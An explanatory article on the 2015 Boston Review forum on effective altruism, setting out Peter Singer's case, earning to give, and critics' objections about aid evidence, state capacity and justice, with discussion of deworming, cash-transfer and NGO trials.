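# The 2015 Boston Review forum on effective altruism: Peter Singer and his critics

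## The forum and Singer's case for doing the most good

Effective altruism is a project and a movement to find out, using evidence and reasoning, what helps others most, and then do it. It developed in the late 2000s and early 2010s, largely among young philosophers in Oxford and young donors in the United States. Its best-known advocate was Peter Singer, an Australian moral philosopher who taught at Princeton. Boston Review, an American magazine of politics and ideas, published a forum on the movement in its July/August 2015 issue and put it online on 6 July. Singer wrote the lead essay, "The Logic of Effective Altruism", and replied to the eleven people who responded to it.

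*From the Editors* (2015), published by HistPhil, listed the forum's eleven respondents. Two were economists: Angus Deaton of Princeton, who won the Nobel prize in economics three months after the forum, and Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared it in 2024. Four were political theorists: Jennifer Rubenstein of the University of Virginia, Iason Gabriel, Emma Saunders-Hastings, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who sat on the board of GiveWell, a leading effective altruist organisation. András Miklós of the University of Rochester wrote about the duties of firms. Paul Brest had been president of the Hewlett Foundation, a large American grant-maker, and Leila Janah was a social entrepreneur. Larissa MacFarquhar wrote for the *New Yorker*, and Catherine Tumber was a historian and journalist. Brest, Reich and Saunders-Hastings were scholars at Stanford's centre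 on philanthropy, Stanford PACS, which had hosted Singer for a public event and a conference in April 2015, according to its article *PACS scholars on effective altruism* (2015).

In his reply in Boston Review, Singer wrote that most of the respondents doubted that effective altruists can identify the interventions that work best and do lasting good. Several also criticized the way of life he recommended, especially the idea that an idealistic graduate might do the most good by working on Wall Street.

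### The movement in 2015

GiveWell, the movement's main charity evaluator, ranked charities by the good they do per dollar. Deaton, a critic, compared it to *Consumer Reports*, the American magazine that tests cars and washing machines. Giving What We Can grew out of a promise by two Oxford graduate students, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. According to the London Review of Books' *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, MacAskill promised to give away anything he earned above £20,000 and Ord anything above £18,000. They asked others to give at least 10 per cent of their income. By October 2016 the group had 2,000 members, who had donated $16 million, or $8,000 each on average, according to Devpolicy's *Peter Singer’s effective altruism* (2016). A sister organisation, 80,000 Hours, advised young people on careers and urged them to consider how much they could earn, and therefore give. Most of the groups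 concentrated on global poverty, with some attention to animals and global risks.

Singer treated giving money as central to effective altruism, but not as the whole of it. In the passage of his essay that HistPhil quotes, he describes effective altruists as living modestly, sharing information about charities, spreading the idea among friends, and giving blood, bone marrow or even a kidney to a stranger.

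### From the drowning child to the most good

The philosophy behind effective altruism is older than the movement. Singer wrote "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" in 1972, partly in response to a famine of the time, as the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* notes. In its best-known passage, the reader imagines walking past a pond where a child is drowning. Wading in will ruin an expensive pair of shoes, but nobody thinks that is a reason to walk on. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* draws a parallel with the children who die of preventable diseases every day, since some of those deaths could be prevented with money that people in rich countries spend on things like shoes.

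Singer's argument has four premises. Death and suffering from want are very bad. Donations can prevent some of them. Many people could give up a good part of what they buy without losing anything morally significant. Anyone who can prevent something very bad at no morally significant cost ought to do so. The third premise is harder to reject than it looks. The *Study Guide Peter Singer's Famine Affluence and Morality* points out that a critic could say every bit of happiness from a purchase counts for something, but that this is far from enough to weigh against a child's life. Singer also had a more demanding version, in which people must give until they would sacrifice something nearly as important as what they prevent. In The New York Review of Books, a reviewer of one of his earlier books applied this version to the magazine's subscribers, whose median household income was $123,600, and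 guessed that they would have to give more than half.

The 2015 essay is gentler. The preface to Singer's book of the same year, *The Most Good You Can Do*, has nearly the same wording and was reprinted by The Life You Can Save, the charity he founded. Singer argues that for people who live in material comfort, keeping the ordinary rules against stealing, cheating, hurting and killing is not enough. A minimally acceptable ethical life means using "a substantial part of our spare resources" to improve the world, and a fully ethical life means doing the most good one can. The passage puts no figure on "substantial". Singer says that very few effective altruists claim to live the fully ethical life, and that most fall somewhere between the two levels and do not see much point in feeling guilty about it. This remark is about whether guilt is useful, and the two-level scheme leaves rather open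 whether a person who stops at the minimum has done anything wrong.

The essay also considers how donors choose whom to help, a choice that the passer-by at the pond, with only one child to save, doesn't face. Donors could choose from nearly a million American charities, which together took in about $200 billion a year, not counting another $100 billion for religious congregations, according to the extract from the essay on the blog beSpacific. Singer complained that people gave most of the $200 billion in emotional response to pictures, and that very few charities were open enough for donors to judge their work. The effective altruism movement was then directing tens of millions of dollars. A total of $50 million, for example, would equal one dollar for every $4,000 of the $200 billion.

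His example of emotional giving was Batkid, in a passage that Gunther (2015) quotes at length in *What's not to like about Effective Altruism?* In 2013 the Make-A-Wish Foundation arranged for Miles Scott, a five-year-old who had been through three years of chemotherapy for leukaemia, to ride around San Francisco in a Batmobile while 20,000 people watched. The foundation would not give the cost, but its average wish cost $7,500, and Singer estimated that this sum would save at least three children from malaria. He argued that if Scott's parents had been offered either a day as Batkid or a cure, they would surely have chosen the cure, so saving a life is worth more than granting a wish. He then asked why that ranking should change when the life belongs to a stranger abroad whom nobody will see on television, and this is the step that someone who rejects his conclusion has to dispute.

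### Matt Wage's sum

Singer's model effective altruist was Matt Wage, a former student who took his Practical Ethics class at Princeton in 2009. In the class readings, Wage found an estimate of what it costs to save a child from a preventable disease. He calculated that he could save about one hundred lives if he earned an average income all his life and gave 10 per cent of it to a highly effective charity. He compared this to running into a burning building and rescuing a hundred people.

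The sum is short:

lives saved = yearly gift × years ÷ cost per life

A hypothetical donor who earns $50,000 a year and gives away a tenth of it, or $5,000, would give $200,000 over a 40-year career. That would save 100 people if saving a life costs $2,000, or 40 people if it costs $5,000.

Estimates of the cost have been nearer the second figure. GiveWell claims to have directed over $1 billion to things like mosquito nets, anti-malarial drugs and vaccinations, saving an estimated 215,000 lives, according to The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?*. That is roughly $4,700 a life, at which Wage's ordinary donor would save about 43 people. This is an average over past grants and may differ from the cost of saving the next life, and Deaton disputed how far such estimates should be believed at all. At the same figure, Batkid's $7,500 would save between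 one and two children instead of three, so Singer's comparison still holds, but by a smaller margin.

Wage could see from the formula that he would save more lives by earning more. Once a donor has found the charity with the lowest cost per life, he can't reduce that cost further, but he can give more each year if his salary is higher. Wage had planned to study philosophy at Oxford, and his senior thesis had won the department's prize. He went to an arbitrage-trading firm instead, because he would have more to give away than a professor would. Boyer, in *Bioethicist Peter Singer Explains Why You Should Make Donations That Save Lives*, reports that Wage gave more than $100,000 in 2013. The donor who gives $5,000 a year would need more than 20 years to match that. Effective altruists call taking a well-paid career in order to donate more "earning to give."

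### Museums and eyesight

Singer wanted donors to compare whole fields as well as charities within a field. Effective altruists call this cause prioritization, which means ranking problems by how much good extra resources would do. For example, in a passage that Stafforini reproduces, Singer wrote that the money the Metropolitan Museum and the Museum of Modern Art had spent and planned to spend on extensions and renovations would have done more good restoring or preserving the sight of people too poor to pay for treatment. He did not think the museums themselves should have spent it that way, because they were bound by their founding deeds and past donors might have sued. His argument was meant for people deciding where to donate next.

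He had made a similar comparison in the *New York Times* in 2013, and arts advocates protested that the world would be dull if all philanthropy went to disease and poverty. Createquity's *Uncomfortable thoughts are we missing the point of effective altruism* (2013) argued that this objection missed the two assumptions that matter. The first is that there can be objective reasons for thinking a gift does more good in one sector than in another, and the second is that people have a moral obligation to do as much good as possible. A donor can accept the first without the second, and many museum donors probably do. They would agree that saving people's sight is worth more than a new wing, but think they may still give to the museum because they love it. On Singer's own scale, they could still meet the minimum if they used a substantial part of their spare money to make the world better in some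 other way.

In a line that Gunther quotes, Brest wondered whether effective altruists are "free-riding on other altruists" who pay for the arts that everyone enjoys. Singer does not address this in his reply. The definition of cause prioritization suggests a partial answer, since it ranks causes by how much good *extra* resources would do. While rich patrons keep the galleries open, the next dollar does more good if it goes to eyesight. If the patrons all left, a dollar would do more for the galleries than it does now, and at some point a consistent effective altruist would have to start giving to them. This answers the charge of inconsistency but not quite the charge of free-riding, because the advice still relies on other people not following it.

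Singer had written that a gift of $100,000 would be enough to keep 1,000 people from going blind with trachoma, an eye infection found mostly in poor, hot countries. Another critique, Financial Advisor's *Harvard University Deserves Ballmer's Millions*, applied this reasoning to a $50 million gift to a university, which would then amount to blinding 50,000 people. (At $100 a person, the figure should be 500,000.) Its more serious objection was that Singer takes the cure for trachoma as given and asks only how to distribute it, whereas cures come out of a civilisation with many purposes, universities among them. This is a fair warning about any ranking that counts only existing treatments. But it supports funding research, and Boyer notes that medical researchers are on Singer's list of the most altruistic careers, alongside founders of charities and high earners who give.

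### Objections to earning to give

Wage's formula leaves out the effect of the job itself on the world. Acemoglu based his objection on this omission and used two imaginary careers to illustrate it.

In Acemoglu's first example, American and European regulators never stopped Microsoft from forming a more effective monopoly, and Bill Gates might then be twice as rich and able to give twice as much. By the formula, his life would have been twice as valuable. The extra money would have come from software buyers, who would also have lost out on products that never reached the market. Counting their losses does not obviously solve the problem. If a dollar does far more good as a mosquito net than as a discount on an operating system, the monopoly may still do more good overall, and someone who finds that conclusion repellent has to object on other grounds. Singer had said that nothing justifies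 breaking the law or blatantly unethical behaviour for the sake of giving, a limit that drew much more attention after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Acemoglu, who wrote that life's choices "seldom come in black and white", gave an example that falls outside this limit, since a monopolist whom the regulators leave alone need not have broken any law.

His second case was a Wall Street trader doing high-speed arbitrage, which many economists regard as socially useless at best. She might instead have become an innovator who earned and gave less but made tools that millions of people valued. Effective altruists have more to say about this case, because the comparison should include both the good she would have done in the other job and what happens at the trading desk if she leaves. Somebody else would probably take her place, make the same trades and give away less. That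 reasoning defends a junior trader like Wage fairly well. It does little for Gates, because nobody else was about to build the same monopoly, and it doesn't make up for the loss of the tools the trader would have made as an innovator.

Acemoglu's last worry was about esteem. Many people see the life of a community activist, or of a doctor in a war zone, as both meaningful and valuable to society, and he feared that a movement that praises maximal earning would gradually erode that esteem. He had the same worry about civic duties such as staying informed, speaking out against injustice and helping people directly. No single career choice causes this harm, so calculating the effects of one career will not reveal it. Acemoglu allowed that his objections would have little force while effective altruists remained "a small, marginal tribe", and at the time they accounted for about one philanthropic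 dollar in several thousand. His concern was what would happen if the best students followed Wage. Singer's reply to Acemoglu addresses only political reform and none of these three points.

Maribel Morey, a co-editor of HistPhil and one of the forum's first readers, asked whether Wage would use Wall Street or be changed by it, since it is hard to succeed in a career without taking on some of its values and spending habits. The number of lives saved depends heavily on how long he keeps giving. Suppose a donor gives in his first year and then has a 5 per cent chance each year of stopping for good. Over a 40-year career he can expect to give for about 17 years, which reduces the hundred lives saved at $2,000 each to 44. A trader who gives twenty times as much as the modest donor could stop much earlier and still give more in total, but he may also be more likely to stop than someone in a philosophy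 department.

Tumber went further than Acemoglu. According to Singer in Boston Review, she claimed that Wage's work "furthers the suffering of global have-nots" and that the job was leaving him "deskilled and degraded". Singer replied that Wage does not think so, and that if Tumber knows better she should say how. That is a reasonable request, but Wage's opinion of his own work is weak evidence, and a movement that asks charities to demonstrate their effects could be expected to ask arbitrage traders to do the same.

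Singer also reported that Tumber objected to quantifying the good done by different options. He inferred that she would be willing to support a charity that prevents blindness in a few people even when the same money would prevent it in many more elsewhere, and said it was hard to know what to say about such a preference. This reply is decisive against someone who refuses to count at all, but it has no force against someone who counts cases of blindness yet objects to measuring blindness and paintings on one scale, as the museum argument requires.

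According to Singer, Janah proposed that the best way to help the poor is to support fair trade, or to start businesses that are environmentally sustainable and pay a living wage. The founder of such a business does good through the work itself and therefore has no harm from it to offset with donations. Singer replied that if Janah's strategy turns out to be more effective, effective altruists will adopt it. That is right in principle, but donations to a charity that distributes nets come with a figure for the cost per life saved. Decent wages have no such figure, so a business that pays them may be ranked lower simply because its benefits are harder to measure. In *A Response to Peter Singer* (2015), Miklós argued that the movement could have more impact if it stopped focusing exclusively on individual philanthropy, because companies also need guidance on weighing their obligations to shareholders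 against those to employees and people the pursuit of profit might harm. Singer agreed that corporations have an important role but did not say what this would imply for someone choosing an employer.

### The emotional cost

MacFarquhar had spent years studying the psychology of people like Wage. Her book *Strangers Drowning: Voyages to the Brink of Moral Extremity* came out later in 2015. In *Moral Renegades*, Simpson (2016) reviewed it alongside a book by MacAskill because both are about whether people should try to live as morally good a life as possible. In the forum, MacFarquhar called effective altruism "the drone program of altruism", a phrase Gunther singled out. Singer preferred the part of her response that described effective altruists moved by the suffering of anonymous people, or by suffering in itself. He thought this should end the myth that they are cold calculators.

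As Singer presents it in Boston Review, her worry was about donors who fund research on a disease because someone close to them had it. Telling them to give wherever the money does most good might "suppress emotional connection" and "crush their moral roots". Singer replied that effective altruists care about consequences, so they will have to change tactics if this happens. He also suggested a compromise, in which a parent whose child has died of leukaemia could make a modest gift to leukaemia research and a larger one to a charity that helps children in developing countries. A parent with $1,000 could give $200 to the research and $800 to the charity, which would keep four-fifths of the effect and some of the emotional connection.

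This is sensible practical advice, and probably close to what many donors already do. But it treats the parent's grief as something to accommodate, while the word "roots" suggests that concern for strangers grows out of concern for one's own people. If so, a movement that trains its members out of caring about their own people may leave them caring less about strangers too. Singer takes the opposite view in his preface to *The Most Good You Can Do*, where he treats the movement itself as evidence that people can widen their moral horizons beyond kin and tribe. A few thousand such people do show that this is possible, but they are little evidence of how the attempt would go for everyone else.

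Brest supported effective altruism but shared some of this unease. Drawing on a lecture MacFarquhar gave at Stanford, he described a young couple living "in total self-denial according to Singer's mandate". Singer put the description to one of the two, Julia Wise. She replied that they did not feel deprived, because although they gave away half their income, the other half was "still a princely sum by world standards" and left plenty of room for what mattered most to them, including bringing up their daughter. Wise is the best judge of whether she is miserable, and Brest was mistaken about that. But she kept giving, and Singer's reply does not quote any donors who tried to live on half their income and gave up, who could better describe the toll.

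## Whether aid works and what it does to governments

The claim that Matt Wage could save a hundred lives depended on an estimate of what it costs to save one, and Angus Deaton did not believe anyone could work out such a price. He argued that experts nearly always dispute the evidence, and that the experiments behind it ignore context and side effects. He also denied that poor children die for lack of a few thousand dollars, and accused the aid industry as a whole of often helping bad rulers stay in power. A donor who shares his doubts about the evidence could still give, with less confidence, but if he is right about bad rulers, giving may do harm.

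### Deworming

Deaton's example of disputed evidence was Deworm the World, which then ranked fourth among GiveWell's top charities. It helps governments give schoolchildren pills that kill parasitic worms. Treatment costs only about $0.50 a child, according to Giving What We Can's *Evidence Action*, so programmes treat every child in an area without testing anyone first. Reviewers for the Cochrane Collaboration, which pools the results of medical studies, endorsed treating infected people but recommended against treating everybody. Deaton allowed that Cochrane might be wrong, but thought it more likely that the benefit varies with the local climate and how people dispose of human waste. Singer replied in Boston Review that Deaton had failed to mention GiveWell's explanation of why the Cochrane report did not directly challenge its recommendation.

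The dispute was partly about how small an effect a study can detect. In *Should the WHO withdraw support for mass deworming?*, Croke, Hicks and colleagues (2017) argued that the 2015 Cochrane analysis was underpowered and would probably have reported no effect on nutrition even if the true effect were large enough to make the pills good value, which at fifty cents a treatment need not be very large. In *Meta-analysis and public policy*, Croke, Hamory and colleagues (2024) pooled the trials again. Where more than 20 per cent of people had worms, repeated mass treatment made children 0.15 kg heavier on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.24) and 0.09 cm taller. There was no clear effect on haemoglobin.

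GiveWell funds deworming mainly because it may raise incomes in adulthood. *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming* (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2020) traced 84 per cent of the sample from a trial in Kenyan schools. People who had received two to three extra years of treatment as children spent 14 per cent more and earned 13 per cent more per hour, though most of the gains were among men and those who had been older when treated. These gains are surprisingly large for a treatment that added 150 grams of body weight, and they come from a single trial. Michael Kremer and Edward Miguel, who ran that trial, also co-wrote the two papers responding to Cochrane.

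But a donor can doubt the income effect and still fund the pills. Suppose two and a half years of treatment cost $1.25, and an adult would otherwise spend $1,000 a year. A 14 per cent gain is worth $140 a year. A donor who sees only a one in fifty chance that the effect is real would still expect a gain of $2.80 a year from spending $1.25 once. So Deaton and GiveWell disagreed partly about whether to pay for a small chance of a large benefit, and better data on worms would not resolve that part.

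GiveWell later became less willing to make this bet. In 2022 it removed four deworming programmes from its list of top charities because it had begun to require a high likelihood of substantial impact, according to Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*, but it kept supporting them from another fund. By August 2025 it no longer considered deworming a high priority and lacked high confidence that continued treatment was cost-effective (GiveWell 2025). In Kenya the share of people with intestinal worms had fallen from about 32 per cent in 2012 to about 6 per cent in 2021–22, and GiveWell planned to stop its support there after 2027. It was still paying for treatment in four Nigerian states where worms remained common, and had earlier estimated that a dollar spent there did 11 to 15 times as much good as a dollar given in cash.

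This is close to Deaton's guess that the value of deworming depends on the place. It does not justify his phrase "nearly always" in dispute, because he had picked one of the most contested programmes on the list. The evidence for mosquito nets is much firmer. William MacAskill, the effective altruist philosopher, cited a review from Cochrane itself among his sources when he defended the nets in *Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism* (2019).

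### What trials leave out

A randomized trial assigns a programme by chance, so researchers can attribute any difference in outcome to the programme. Deaton objected that trials consider only immediate effects and cannot reveal wide-ranging unintended consequences. The twenty-year follow-up in Kenya shows that a trial can also measure long-term effects, at least for one programme. A trial that only compares people who received something with people who didn't cannot detect the wider consequences, but researchers can also design trials to measure effects on bystanders.

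*Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) draws on a randomized trial in rural western Kenya. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash with no conditions, sent $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households, mostly in 2015 and 2016. The sum was about three-quarters of what such a household spends in a year. The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages received cash, and whether a third or two-thirds of the villages in an area did, so they could also measure the effects on people nearby who received none. Those neighbours ended up with higher incomes, and prices rose by only about 0.2 per cent more in areas that received more cash. The price result addresses the worry that transfers make life more expensive for people left out, though only for one region.

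### Whether money saves children

Deaton wrote that "children are not dying for the lack of a few thousand dollars". He pointed to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, where he blamed the deaths on disorganized and underfunded health services and on people's well-founded distrust of their governments and of foreigners. ("Underfunded" gives away a little of the argument.)

Singer answered by quoting Deaton's book *The Great Escape* (2013), which called the case for aid against diseases such as HIV/AIDS and smallpox "strong". MacAskill found a longer passage in the same book, where Deaton credits health campaigns aimed at single diseases with saving millions of lives. Handing out mosquito nets is one such campaign. Deaton could consistently praise these campaigns and still think that aid as a whole does political damage, but it is hard to see how he could hold that money doesn't save children.

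The Kenyan trial tests the claim directly, because GiveDirectly supplied only money. Walker and colleagues found that, among recipient households with a pregnancy during the payment period, deaths before the age of one fell by 48 per cent, from roughly 40 to roughly 21 per 1,000 births. The main comparison covers 6,347 births, and the result remains statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes (p = 0.04). Women around the time of childbirth worked 24 fewer hours a week, and hospital deliveries rose by 45 per cent. The effect on deaths disappeared when the last payment arrived before the third trimester.

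Deaton could reply that these babies needed a health service that works. Kenya had a programme to abolish fees for maternity care, but many women still paid. A delivery cost $60 on average at a facility with a doctor and $28 at one without. But a death can have two causes, and removing either may prevent it. A better government would have made the hospital free; without one, families used the cash to pay the bill. Infant deaths also fell substantially in areas far from any hospital, where there was little sign that women used more health care, so the money must have helped in other ways too, probably through food and rest.

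The trial gives less support to the idea that a few thousand dollars is enough to save a life. If 1,000 households with a pregnancy get $1,000 each and 19 fewer infants die, each life saved costs about $53,000, leaving out the cost of delivering the cash and the families' other gains. This is more than ten times the roughly $4,700 per life that GiveWell's overall figures imply. Walker and colleagues calculate that cash aimed at women in the third trimester would do much better, about as well as several interventions that the World Health Organization recommends.

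A much larger and crueller test began in 2025, when the United States effectively closed USAID, its main aid agency. Terry (2026), in *Foreign Aid and the Performance of Bureaucrats*, describes a shift towards direct transfers to other governments while several European countries also cut their aid. Projected death tolls can't settle the argument with Deaton, because forecasters calculate them by multiplying the lost funding or treatments by an assumed effect on mortality, and Deaton disputes the size of that effect. Comparing the number of deaths counted with a credible estimate of how many people would have died without the cuts could settle it. In August 2025, GiveWell wrote that Deworm the World had reported no changes to its plans for the year because of the cuts, but that governments might lose staff whose expenses foreign aid had covered.

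### Rwanda

The most heated exchange was over Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda. Deaton wrote that Kagame had turned Singer's utilitarian arithmetic against his own people. In Deaton's account, Kagame had become a favourite of donors by providing health care for mothers and children, and was in effect "farming" Rwandan children, letting more of them live in exchange for support for his oppressive rule.

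A Rwandan physician who blogs as Dr. Agnes (2015) posted a furious reply at Boston Review. She pointed out that all Rwandans had access to health insurance and that maternal mortality had fallen at an unprecedented rate. She asked whether Deaton thought the country would be more democratic if its government neglected basic needs. She called Deaton's argument racist for assuming that an African president sees children as a commodity to sell to foreigners. She also noted that Singer had defended his own work against Deaton without mentioning the charge against Kagame.

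Rwanda's health record doesn't refute Deaton, as she recognized, because his argument assumes that the children are surviving. Her question is harder for him to answer, because he offered no evidence about Kagame's motives, and politicians everywhere hope that people will support them for keeping children alive. His better argument is that a ruler who gets his revenue from donors needs his citizens' consent less than one who has to tax them. To test this in Rwanda, Deaton would have had to work out how Kagame would have governed without aid, which he didn't do. He also didn't weigh the extra repression against the lives saved, as a donor would still have to.

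Effective altruists also had a narrower defence, which was that aid sceptics mostly study money that passes from one government to another, whereas individual donors, as MacAskill pointed out, give to charities. In *The role of economics in ethics*, the economist Rachel Glennerster likewise read Deaton's piece as mainly an attack on governmental aid policies. A shipment of nets is harder to steal or divert to the police than a transfer to the treasury. But the two kinds of aid aren't fully separate, because a health ministry that no longer has to buy nets can spend the money on something else.

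### Charities beside the state

Daron Acemoglu objected that when outsiders bypass governments to provide services that citizens expect from the state, it becomes harder to build trust in the state and to interest people in politics. It also becomes harder to develop the state's capacity, meaning its ability to raise revenue, deliver services and enforce its laws. He compared charities that provide health care to vigilantes who fight crime. People may welcome vigilantes at first, but they have little reason to pay for police when someone else protects them. He was most worried about places like Pakistan, Nigeria and Haiti, where relations between state and society were already poor.

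Acemoglu's and Deaton's criticisms have conflicting implications for donors. Rwanda's government runs the services it is praised for, as Acemoglu thought governments should, but Deaton condemned the donors who paid for them. A charity may weaken a government by bypassing it, or strengthen whoever is in charge by working through it. No way of delivering aid satisfies both critics everywhere, so a donor has to judge which danger is greater in a particular country.

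Clough (2015), in *Effective altruism's political blind spot*, published by Boston Review on 14 July, applied this worry to places where charities work alongside state welfare programmes. She argued that randomized trials tend to miss effects on institutions, so effective altruists may weaken democratic accountability and leave the most disadvantaged people with worse state services. For example, the families most able to complain about a bad government clinic may move to the charity's clinic, leaving officials to hear fewer complaints from those who stay. A trial that follows only the charity's patients would record a success. Clough wanted effective altruists to consider a wider range of evidence and to support groups that hold the state to account.

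A blog post from that August, *Effective Altruism, RCTs, NGOs, & the Government End-Game* (2015), took the other side, arguing that the best charities deliver services where the government can't, help officials build capacity, and try out ideas that governments can copy. Several Kenyan governors had already approached GiveDirectly about cash programmes for their counties. The blogger admitted that each side had a theory and some anecdotes, and that only quantitative evidence would settle the question.

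Some of that evidence came from a randomized trial in Uganda. *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2020) studied 127 poor villages. In June 2010 a large international NGO entered 66 of them, chosen at random, and recruited local people to visit households with basic medicines and health advice. The government had a similar scheme that relied on unpaid volunteers, and 73 of the 127 villages had a volunteer. The NGO's workers earned about $19 a month by selling household goods on their visits. In about half of the villages that had a government volunteer, the NGO hired that person.

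The results two and a half years later depended on whom it had hired:

| Villages the NGO entered | Households visited by any health worker | Infant deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|
| No government volunteer beforehand | up 33 percentage points | down 84 |
| NGO hired the government volunteer | down 24 points | up 64 |
| NGO hired a second person | up 7 points (not statistically significant) | down 39 |

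The first row is a causal estimate because the villages the NGO entered were chosen at random. Its hiring was not random, so Deserranno and colleagues treat the other two rows as descriptive. They explain the middle row by suggesting that the volunteers who cared most about money switched to the NGO, then spent their hours selling soap and fortified oil, which the NGO paid them to do, instead of giving free care, which it didn't. There was harm in the first group too, where schools were 5 percentage points less likely to have opened in the past week, probably because the NGO had hired some of the teachers.

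So Acemoglu was right that a charity can drain a weak state's capacity, and can do so quickly. The NGO nevertheless seems to have saved lives overall. If the three groups made up 30, 18 and 18 of the 66 villages and had similar numbers of births, infant deaths fell by about 31 per 1,000 on average. A trial that reported only this average would have hidden the harm in more than a quarter of the villages, which illustrates Deaton's point about context. Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian (2024) conclude more cautiously in *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* that the NGO displaced government care where skilled workers were scarce and added to it where they were relatively abundant.

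Official aid can have the same effect. Terry summarizes research by Maria Nagawa on civil servants in Uganda's central government, where donors often pay allowances to officials who work on their projects. An extra $10,000 a year in allowances made an official 28 percentage points more likely to choose a project, and officials who got the project they preferred spent less time on their ordinary duties. Terry recommends that donors send more of their money through the government's budget, which would ease Acemoglu's concern but add to Deaton's.

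Deworm the World, the charity Deaton singled out, supports government programmes rather than replacing the state in this way. It trains teachers, helps officials buy drugs on time and checks how many children got their pills. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) on about $10 million of grants in India cites government figures showing that coverage rose from about 55 per cent before the charity's help to 80 per cent three years after it began. But GiveWell had not paid for surveys at the start and couldn't tell how much coverage would have risen anyway. One state official responsible for some 20 health programmes said that the help freed her to work on the others. The government had also come to rely on the charity's monitoring data, which suggests that the charity was supplying capacity the state still lacked. The end of GiveWell's support in Kenya should show whether the government there will continue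 deworming without it. GiveWell put the chance that the government would carry out some deworming with its own money in 2028 at 65 per cent, assuming that no other partner stepped in.

Acemoglu's and Clough's deeper concerns were whether aid changes how much people trust their government and how much they demand of it. Neither the Kenyan nor the Ugandan trial shows whether it does.

### Growth and Temkin's dilemma

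Acemoglu also objected that nobody can measure the full value of a donated dollar. Some of the difficulty is moral, since a donor has to decide how much more it matters to save a one-year-old than to send a six-year-old to school. But he thought the bigger difficulty was working out how a charity affects economic growth, which has done more than anything else to lift people out of poverty. He called this "essentially impossible." If growth depends on political institutions, a watchdog such as Amnesty International might do more for the poor than a charity that distributes vaccines.

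MacAskill largely conceded the point about measurement. He thought a reasonable person could believe either that aid has a modest positive effect on growth or that nobody knows, because there are only about 80 countries to compare and donors give more to the poorer ones. Long-term studies of individuals don't settle the question. Kenyans who took deworming pills earned more, but some of them may have got jobs that would otherwise have gone to their neighbours, which would add nothing to national income. But the same uncertainty applies to Amnesty. Acemoglu gave a reason to be less confident that vaccines should rank above Amnesty, but he gave no estimate to show that Amnesty should rank higher.

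MacAskill was replying to Larry Temkin, a philosopher who had used Deaton's book to argue that the duties of the rich to the global poor are less clear than Singer claimed. MacAskill said that Temkin relied on one chapter of the book for almost all of his empirical claims and admitted he had offered no evidence for his worries. MacAskill argued that donors need to know about the best charities they can find, and that they can learn little about those from the record of aid in general, just as researchers can learn little about whether turmeric treats depression from the record of herbal remedies in general. He did not claim that bed nets have no side effects. They probably contribute to insecticide resistance, and distributing them may take skilled workers away from other jobs.

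Temkin had anticipated this. He suggested that donors to excellent charities might each do the best thing available, yet together do more harm than good. MacAskill replied that if each gift does more good than harm, a million such gifts will too. He could imagine exceptions, for example if the benefits add up while the harms multiply, but knew of no evidence for one.

A simpler exception fits Acemoglu's worry rather well. Suppose ten charities in one country each do 10 units of good, but once a few of them have arrived, citizens stop expecting anything from their government, which does 150 units of harm. If one charity left, the country would lose 10 units and the citizens would not change their minds, so each charity is right to stay. Yet together they have left the country 50 units worse off, and an evaluator who asks what one more donation would achieve will approve all ten. The harm that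 Deserranno and colleagues found in Uganda is different because it occurred village by village, and a careful charity could avoid it by not hiring government volunteers. A nationwide loss of faith in government would not appear in a village trial, because the villages without the programme would have suffered it too.

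## Justice, democracy and political reform

The forum's political theorists, Iason Gabriel, Rob Reich, Jennifer Rubenstein and Emma Saunders-Hastings, would have objected to effective altruism even if GiveWell's estimates were all accurate and its charities never weakened a government. They doubted that welfare is the only thing donors should care about, and they asked who gets to decide how to promote it. Much of their case depends on value pluralism, the view that several things, such as welfare, justice and liberty, matter in themselves and that none can replace the others.

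### The worst off

Gabriel quoted Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of GiveWell, as saying that he and his colleagues were not interested in "justice as an end in itself" or "liberty as an end in itself." Gabriel accepted that effective altruists often support equality and human rights because both tend to raise welfare. But a donor who cares only about total welfare will pass over people who are disabled, illiterate or far from a road whenever someone else is cheaper to help.

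Gabriel made this argument at length in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*. He criticised a thick version of effective altruism, in which "good" means total welfare and the evidence comes from trials and cost-effectiveness figures. He distinguished it from a thin version, in which people should do the most good but the meaning of "good" is left open. In one example, a donor can fund a programme for literate men in cities, which lifts many of them out of poverty, or one for illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside, which raises total welfare by less. Under the thick version, the donor should choose the men's programme. If donors always reason this way, the worst-off people never receive help.

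How much this matters depends on how much extra weight the worst off deserve. Suppose the men's programme produces 100 units of welfare and the widows' programme produces 80. A donor should then choose the widows' programme if a gain to the widows counts for more than 1.25 times as much as an equal gain to the men. Effective altruists already favour poorer people to some extent, because a dollar matters more to someone who has less. If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to income, it is worth twice as much to a household living on $1 a day as to one living on $2. The poorer household should then come first unless reaching it costs more than twice as much. The very poorest may well cost that much more to reach, since they tend to have several problems at once.

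Gabriel did not show that GiveWell had ever made such a choice. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion *Iason Gabriel writes what's wrong with effective altruism* complained that he relied on what he imagined GiveWell would do in a contrived thought experiment. Gabriel's own paper gives bed nets as a counterexample, which he credits to Nick Beckstead of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making and research group that grew out of GiveWell. The nets go to some of the world's poorest people and save children who would otherwise die in infancy, so they do well by either standard.

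Singer replied in Boston Review that there is "no party line" on justice and that not all effective altruists would agree with Karnofsky. According to the EA Forum discussion, Gabriel had cited a survey in which 69 per cent of the effective altruists sampled were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results alone. The movement probably leaned Karnofsky's way, but the figure doesn't prove that most of those sampled sided with him, because a consequentialist can count a fair distribution as a good result. Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017), in *Effective altruism*, developed Singer's answer, arguing that Gabriel had roughly equated the movement with utilitarianism applied to global health, and that it is much broader in its ethics, causes and methods.

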